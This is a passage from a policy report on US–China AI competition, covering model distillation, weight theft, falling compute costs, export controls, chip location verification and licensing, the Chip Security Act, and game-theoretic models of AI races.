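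Some of the details don't support so strong a claim. The agencies list the American models from which DeepSeek took material to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of those models existed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have later updates of R1 and V3 in mind, but the list still wouldn't account for how the original versions came to rival American models.

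The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 appeared later in July. Moonshot could have improved a nearly finished model in that time, but not built one from scratch.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Zhipu's progress in hacking supports them to some extent. Mythos Preview was never publicly available, so Zhipu would have struggled to distil it at scale, yet Zhipu's own model could build comparable exploits five months later. Zhipu did have other models to distil, though, and the agencies say it had taken billions of tokens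 from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, perhaps by months, but measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without answers from American models.

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and they have a point. Every AI laboratory uses it, and American ones distil their own models, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. The article argues that a ban would be technically unenforceable, and it distinguishes the technique from the fraud some companies use to get answers from other companies' models. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against the theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitment.

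American developers can make that fraud harder. The agencies advise them to look for accounts that use far more than a normal subscriber would, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects will also get worse answers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened penalties too, saying that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). American firms often need a licence to supply companies on that list, which already included Zhipu when it released the most cyber-capable open model so far.

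### Stealing the weights

Theft gives the thief the whole model, with no lag and no missing skills. RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attacker that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
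| 4 | Leading state hacking services in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's researchers thought level 5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies, and developers don't claim to have reached it. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That goal falls short of level 4. Google DeepMind's framework recommends level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 only for those that could fully automate AI research. These are the companies' own goals and descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how a real attack would go.

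Model weights are somewhat easier to protect because the files are large. If a company limits the data leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, and the company has that long to notice. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 measures. These limits do little against somebody who can change them or walk out with a drive.

A stolen frontier model may spread less than a published one, because the state that stole it has good reason to keep it secret. The main danger is to the balance between states, since a state that is behind could suddenly catch up. Chip limits would then restrict only how many copies of the model it could run.

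### The falling cost of a given capability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's work on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The cost has fallen 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold drop takes

ln(1,000) / ln(13) = 6.9 / 2.56 ≈ 2.7 years.

The cost of a new level of capability falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year soon after a model reaches it and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Competition may be one reason, since a company can charge more while it has no rivals. If the quarterly rate slows evenly over those two years and then holds steady, a thousandfold drop still takes about 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower general rate of five- to tenfold a year, which would put the same drop at 3 to 4.3 years.

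Epoch AI's figures measure what a customer pays, per test question, to run a model that is already trained. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. OpenAI trained both models with resources that few others have, and it could still filter or refuse requests to the cheaper one. The price drop made the ability affordable to anyone with an account, but it didn't let a new company train a model like Luna for a thirteenth of the money a year later.

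Training costs fall more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years. The working assumption used earlier for legal thresholds is that better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model with a given level of capability by about three-quarters each year, so a thousandfold drop would take about five years.

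The cost of running a model matters more for proliferation once its weights are public, because users then need no permission and pay only for the chips. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people overestimate the threat from open models, since frontier models are also getting cheaper to run. This is a good argument about business, but it is weaker for misuse, because a criminal who wants a model that won't refuse has little use for a cheaper frontier model that will.

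### Why the leaders meet dangers first

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the "performance effect", each developer gets a better model for the same money. In their notation, performance depends on investment *i* through two functions, one for hardware and one for algorithms:

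p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, better hardware gives every developer more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give them more performance per operation. The developer that spends most therefore stays ahead, even as others gain abilities that were once out of their reach.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls fourfold each year. A company with $1 million could train such a model after 3.3 years, and a group with $10,000 could do so after 6.6 years. If the leading developer keeps spending $100 million, after 3.3 years it can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. In practice, leading developers have also raised their spending and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

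The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to encounter a new danger. Governments can learn about most dangers by watching a few companies, and those companies can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues add several qualifications. A company that doesn't test properly may discover an ability only after its customers do. Specialised biological models can be dangerous with little compute. And if extra performance stops being useful, the followers catch up with the leader.

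The basic model also assumes that developers can use only AI models they have trained themselves, an assumption the paper later drops. In the example, the company with $1 million waits more than three years to train the model itself. If someone else publishes a comparable one, the company waits three to eight months, judging by the measured lags.

### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available. *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that governments should use this time to make society harder to attack. Trying to deny the ability to everyone permanently would require increasingly intrusive control, because the cost keeps falling and more people can afford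 it.

Toner's argument weakens the case for chip limits as a permanent barrier, but it can strengthen the case for using them to gain time. An extra six months would roughly double the current buffer in cybersecurity. That time is useless if defenders don't have the new model or don't know what it can do.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of its Mythos models to organisations that defend software, is the best example of giving them both. About two months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, and before the government's June directive interrupted the work, Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Cody.

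After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. AI speeds up the search much more than the installation, and a hospital may run old software for years. A published repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. How much Glasswing achieved therefore depends on how many machines had the repairs by September, when Zhipu's model made similar abilities available to anyone, and can't be judged from the number of flaws found.

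The evidence on what happened next is ambiguous. In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Zhipu's model was better at hacking at the time, so the attackers apparently didn't need the newest capability. However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release. Defenders may have kept up, or criminals may not yet have learned to use the new tools.

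A buffer of five months is much less useful in biology, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as software companies can send a repair to millions of computers. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They want governments to act early where attackers have such an advantage, including by restricting the spread of the capability. For those dangers, delay has to come mostly from keeping the model weights private.

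### Open models and what export law can still reach

Open models have large benefits. Companies can adapt them, keep customers' data on their own machines and go on using them if a supplier raises its prices or a government intervenes. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day loss of Fable 5 boosted Chinese developers of open alternatives for this reason. Independent researchers can also study an open model in ways a closed one doesn't allow. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a joint letter against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it days later, according to CEPA. Nvidia has an obvious interest in open models, since anyone who runs one needs chips.

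An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have duties to reduce risk. That position is stronger, because most of the benefits come from the whole range of open models, while the worst risks come from the few most capable ones. A developer could publish most models freely and hold back the weights of one with a dangerous capability until defenders had used their months of lead time to prepare. A US law could require this of American developers but not of Moonshot or Z.ai, and any system of permission to publish would raise First Amendment problems.

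Export controls have a poor record with information that is already public. In the 1990s American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had distributed his own email encryption program, but by 1996 they had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls. After a 2013 international agreement on hacking software, the department proposed a rule so vague that it covered ordinary security testing, and had to withdraw it. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. Controlling open weights would also end open access, because developers would have to check who downloads them, and it would do little about misuse at home, as an article in Just Security points out.

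Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the government can restrict the chips that a foreign developer buys or rents to train its next model. It can also require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad, though BIS removed its general control on them in November 2026 and would need a new one. After publication, the government can still limit the chips that a foreign company needs to offer the model to millions of people, but it has much less power over a small group running one copy.

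The Chinese government could do more to limit the spread of Chinese open models than any American agency could. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it is apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Even if adopted for commercial reasons, such restrictions would slow the spread of new capabilities, though models already published would remain available.

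## Chips that report or limit their own use

Once a customer has a chip, the government that licensed the sale has few ways of knowing where the chip is or what it is computing. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports this information or stops the chip from working outside set limits. The simplest kind needs only new software on chips that Nvidia already sells. The most ambitious would seal every AI chip in with a second processor that checks everything going in or out.

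Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or commercial system exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no new research. The third category is plausible mechanisms with no prototype, and the last is ideas that nobody yet knows how to build.

| Mechanism | What a regulator learns | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
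| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs a large cluster | Currently deployable for rough detection |
| Software that recognises AI training from usage data | Whether a job is training | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is using the chips | Near-term |
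| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing each chip has done | Requires research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Among the least mature |
| Limits enforced by the hardware | That a chip can't break a given rule | Among the least mature |

The methods in the first four rows work best with honest operators, because they rely on records and sites that the operator controls. Ansari's main finding is that the last three, which rival states would need most, are the furthest from ready. Location checks belong near the top by the same definitions, since engineers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100.

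### Timing a reply

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. Recent data-centre chips hold a secret key with which they can sign messages, so a signature shows which chip a message came from. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

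d = c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that gives

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km.

The chip is usually much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables take detours and signing takes time. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It is harder to show this for a chip in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. The server would have to be in the city and get its reply in less than a millisecond.

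An owner can make a chip look further from the server by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer would require extracting the chip's key and using it to reply from another machine near the server. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A smuggled chip will probably never reply, so regulators need a rule about how long a chip may go without replying before someone has to account for it.

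The check doesn't expose the data on the chip or the chip's exact address. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass. Satellite positioning wouldn't work for this check, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

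Location checks are cheap by the industry's standards. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 servers worldwide, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth $2.5 billion.

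Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

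Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their own chips for BIS audits. It is therefore more useful for clearing honest customers than for catching dishonest ones, though a refusal to install it would be a warning sign. The requirement also leaves out buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as the brokers in the Supermicro case. Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators that the tool helps but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

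### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials check whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Companies would also have to tell BIS when the mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.

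The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 accepts periodic audits of the buyer's site as an alternative to a mechanism in the chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose the method. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, instead says chipmakers can use any feasible method. If chipmakers can choose, they have a reason to pick the least demanding option.

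The committee's version also gives the government more time than the original bill did:

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
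| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the defence bill that now includes the act becomes law in December 2026, the committee's timetable would require basic checks by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030.

Rehman's best criticism is that the text requires "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a company that knows the date could move or borrow chips before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a draft of the act also didn't explain how officials would verify a location if someone had broken into the protected part of the chip, or what would happen to a customer that sent false signals.

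### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, was quoted in *MIT Technology Review* as saying that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

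Foster wants the act to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but the claim is easy to believe. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also accuses the trade associations of setting an impossible condition by wanting the technology proven at global scale before any law requires it. Nvidia has decided to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which largely settles that a chipmaker can run basic location checks.

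Other parts of the industry's case are stronger. Major chip redesigns take two or three years, as Transformer notes, so a short deadline is feasible only if a software update is enough. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security, says the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's processors, and IAPS thinks the update could take as little as six months. But no public test has shown that the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler with physical access to the chip.

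### Licences that run out

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it can't stop anyone from using it. With a usage licence, the chip works only while it holds a valid signed file from the chipmaker or a government. The file might expire on a set date or after a certain amount of computing. An H100 at full rated speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a licence for that many operations would last about a month in constant use. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop when its licence ran out, because nobody would renew the licence.

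Renewing a chip's licence shows that the registered owner still has the chip, or is at least still willing to apply for the licence. If the licence is measured in operations, the issuer also learns roughly how heavily the chip is used, but nothing about the models or data on it.

Intel has already sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. The hard part is making the lock strong enough to resist an owner who has months to attack it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations and data traffic, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But they are meant for debugging and software can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined attacker.

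Petrie has proposed scattering about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would check the licence independently and could shut off circuits that the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would have no protective case, but an attacker would have to defeat many of them. This design needs new chips, and Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely.

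Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. His first plan, in May 2025, also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Licences would limit smuggling far more than location checks would, but whoever issues them could also switch off a foreign data centre. A fault in the licensing system could shut down many data centres at once.

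### Proving how a model was trained

A regulator that lets a company have many chips may still want to know what the company trained on them. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check. Software on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any weight changes, but it can't be used to recover the weights. The developer would separately keep a detailed record of every large training run.

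An inspector would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the record that explains each one. The inspector would then repeat short stretches of each training run to check whether the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights. Doing this in a secure facility would keep the model and data from leaking. A developer who had broken a limit on training would have to provide a record that shows the violation, a false record that fails the test, or no record at all.

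The sample can be small. Suppose that a secret run uses 1 per cent of a country's AI chips and the inspector picks 300 chips at random. The chance of picking at least one from the secret run is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A sample of 300 chips would be enough whether a country had 100,000 chips or 10 million. But inspectors need a full list of chips to draw the sample from, so Shavit's scheme also depends on tracking who buys and owns the chips.

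Fingerprints could also help to separate training from inference, because training constantly changes a model's weights, while answering questions leaves them the same. Usage data is less conclusive. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power use is even less conclusive, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw power in much the same way.

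Software could take the fingerprints on some existing chips, so the proof itself is a bigger obstacle than the need for new hardware. Two chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, so repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. The inspector has to allow for small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something within that allowance. Researchers have tested parts of the idea on small models, but no government uses it, and Ansari classes proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

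### Watching the links between chips

A regulator could also monitor or limit the fast links between chips that training depends on. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip could communicate at high speed only with other chips in an approved group. A buyer could still use the group for smaller jobs but couldn't wire many groups together into a supercomputer.

Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could slow joint training while still letting the chips serve users. When several groups together train copies of a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, each group has to share about 200 gigabytes of changes after every step, and a step may take ten seconds. Answering a user takes less than a kilobyte of text per second. If each group's outside connection carried only one gigabyte per second, the group could still serve a million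 users at once, but sharing the changes from one training step would take 200 seconds. The monitor would need to measure only the volume of traffic, so the contents could stay secret.

The H100's existing counters already track some of this traffic, and an operator could install monitoring equipment in an existing data centre sooner than new chips would arrive. Enforcing a fixed set is still a proposal. It would also work poorly for reinforcement learning, which can now take as much compute as pretraining, because many chips are used in that stage to generate attempts at problems. Those chips send back mostly text and need new weights only occasionally, so from outside they look much like chips serving customers.

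Developers have also found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing the changes. If each site ran 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, the 200-second delay in the example would add only 4 per cent to the training time. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The training run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

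A government could do this on a larger scale. Matching Grok 4's compute in six months would take about 80,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. If the chips were split among 80 sites, each group of 1,000 would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, less than a seven-hundredth of the capacity of Amazon's site in Indiana. Satellites would be unlikely to pick out such buildings. The developer would need more equipment and staff, and the model would probably lose some quality as the number of sites grows.

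Ansari notes that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud companies. Mechanisms on the chips themselves are less affected. A location check still locates each chip, a meter still counts its operations, and matching fingerprints could show that chips in 80 buildings are training the same model. Decentralised training strengthens the case for monitoring chips instead of buildings, but it also means relying more on the less mature tools.

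### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine several of these functions. A "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip and monitor its instructions and all data going in or out. It could count operations, stop the chip from running without a licence, or sign a statement that a training run had stayed below a limit. Outsiders would see the signed statement but not the model or data. The rules would be software, so governments could agree to change them as AI changed. The device would disable itself if someone tried to break in.

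Two rival states would both have to trust this processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough. Chipmakers hurry products to market, and a hidden weakness can be very hard to find. People have long suspected the American NSA of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards.

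They suggest that each side could build its own guarantee processor, with both installed in every device. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither side could exploit a secret flaw in the one it built. The device could also have two cases, one inside the other, with each side making one. If one set of protections added 5 per cent to the cost of a chip, two might add 10 per cent.

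Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random one in every 1,000 finished devices apart. If someone slipped *n* compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that sampling finds at least one compromised device is 63 per cent if 1,000 are compromised and more than 99 per cent if 5,000 are, but only 0.1 per cent if one is. A state that wanted to break a limit on training would need thousands of compromised devices and would probably be caught. One compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, so sampling does much less to prevent theft.

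Ansari finds a single sealed processor easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip by checking all its traffic. FlexHEG is still a design, and it would take at least as long as on-chip metering, which would take five and a half to eight years.

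### Old chips, Chinese chips and hostile owners

Any mechanism that needs new hardware would not cover existing chips. Its coverage could still grow quickly, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If that continues and owners retire no chips, the total computing power of AI chips will grow about 2.5-fold a year. Chips sold after a new requirement took effect would then provide 60 per cent of that total after one year, 84 per cent after two and more than 97 per cent after four.

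The remaining few per cent could still be dangerous. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's needs about 80,000 H100s for six months, less than half of one per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An owner could keep that many old chips unnoticed unless governments had registered them first. Aarne and Petrie think that such stocks would need managing but that consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. Frontier models will move well beyond Grok 4 in the meantime, so old chips would be a bigger problem for stopping the spread of known capabilities than for limiting the newest models.

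American law also can't require these mechanisms in chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design. China would have to agree to any scheme that covered its own industry. An export rule can work without China's agreement, but it would leave Chinese-designed chips unmonitored.

A state that owns the chips is the hardest attacker to stop because it can study them for years in its own laboratories, order a factory to cooperate, or refuse to let inspectors in. Ansari therefore recommends the standard used in nuclear inspections, where a seal shows that a container has been opened even though it can't stop a government from opening it. This would give other states a warning and some time to respond, which is mainly useful if they have already agreed what to do.

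### Backdoors, privacy and lost sales

China has objected to chip tracking even on products the United States allows it to buy. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Days later, a senior American official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to track chips better, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

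Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea. Any feature that lets an outsider control a chip gives attackers a target. The Clipper chip, an American device from the 1990s, supports this concern. It encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen in, and a researcher soon found a flaw in it.

The kill-switch objection is much weaker against location checks, because signing a random number doesn't give anyone control of the chip. It does apply to usage licences, which are kill switches by design. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have a stronger case when they distinguish the two. According to CSIS, the draft required the Commerce Department to make sure that mandated mechanisms don't create exploitable weaknesses, and it postponed more invasive features, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

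Privacy is a smaller problem if a system reports only a rough distance. A full register of chips and their owners would reveal more, including where a foreign government keeps its military or intelligence computers. The committee's text lets the Commerce Department keep such a register but doesn't require it to. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

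The commercial objection to these chips is that foreign customers will buy from someone else. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking isn't yet viable and could do more harm than good while Washington is making AI deals with other governments. The Foundation for American Innovation argues instead that officials can approve more exports if they can confirm where chips end up.

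Most customers have few alternatives to Nvidia for now, since Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for Chinese buyers. A data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf is therefore unlikely to stop buying from Nvidia over a location check that costs it almost nothing. But it might well hesitate to buy a chip that Washington could switch off, especially after losing access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

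## Whether controls calm or speed the race between states

The United States limits chip exports partly to stay ahead of China. The controls could make the race safer if the United States uses its extra time to take care, or more dangerous if China hurries to catch up. Theorists have studied both reactions, and after four years of controls we can compare the theory with what the two governments have done.

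### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

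A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

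| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is then likely to be strong enough not to need to take risks.

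The surprising result is that knowledge is dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut safety before the rival does. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a chip control doubled the lead, the leader could afford complete safety. But if the control also doubled the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before. Much of the dispute over chip controls is about which of these two numbers they change more.

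### Two states, careful or rushed

A simpler game with invented numbers shows why a large lead might help. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, coming second is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if the winner was careful and 25 per cent if it rushed. Two states that behave the same way have equal chances, but a state that rushes alone wins 90 per cent of the time. Its average result is then

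0.9 × 0.75 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 40 = 71.3.

The same method gives a state's average result in each case:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 66.5 | 36.5 |
| State rushes | 71.3 | 52.5 |

Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both states rush. Each ends up with 52.5, when each could have had 66.5 if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent instead of 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one state is careful, the chance of disaster falls only from 25 to 23 per cent, because the rushing rival will probably win.

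The risk falls if one state has a lead so large that it wins 90 per cent of the time even when it is careful and its rival rushes, and 99 per cent of the time when both behave the same way. Against a rushing rival, the leader's payoff is 88.5 if it is careful and 74.6 if it rushes, so it is careful. The laggard still rushes, because rushing raises its payoff from 38.6 to 41.7. But the chance of disaster is only 7 per cent, because the careful state nearly always wins.

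A modest lead wouldn't be enough to make a state careful. Suppose that the leader would win half the time by being careful and 90 per cent of the time by rushing. Its expected payoff would be 62.5 from being careful and 70.5 from rushing, so it would rush. A chip control that gives a state a small advantage may therefore not change its behaviour, though a bigger advantage would make caution worthwhile.

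### What rivals can see of each other

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information seems to count against inspections and openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which rivals react to each other over time. Two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each would continue while the proportional gain in profit from another step exceeded the added risk of disaster. Past that point, each wants to stop if the other does, and both stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped.

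If news that a rival has stopped arrives slowly, the firms may never stop, in which case a disaster is certain. The same happens if neither firm believes the other would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. The two results don't really conflict, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, while the teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are and make a single choice. A treaty inspector would want to confirm that training has stopped without revealing how good the newest model is.

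A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one kind of equilibrium, the follower always races, and the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research. Two level rivals are better off keeping pace with safety research than racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

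Here λ measures the yearly risk from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full-speed development, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they advance together at full speed. If that rate is 30 per cent a year and safety research moves at half speed, both firms do better by keeping pace with it once the risk reaches 15 per cent a year. Either firm may still be tempted to break away. The temptation grows if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that does so can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

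Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think that both models may apply to the United States and China. Governments have other motives, such as prestige and military strength, and nobody can measure the risk of disaster as the models require.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

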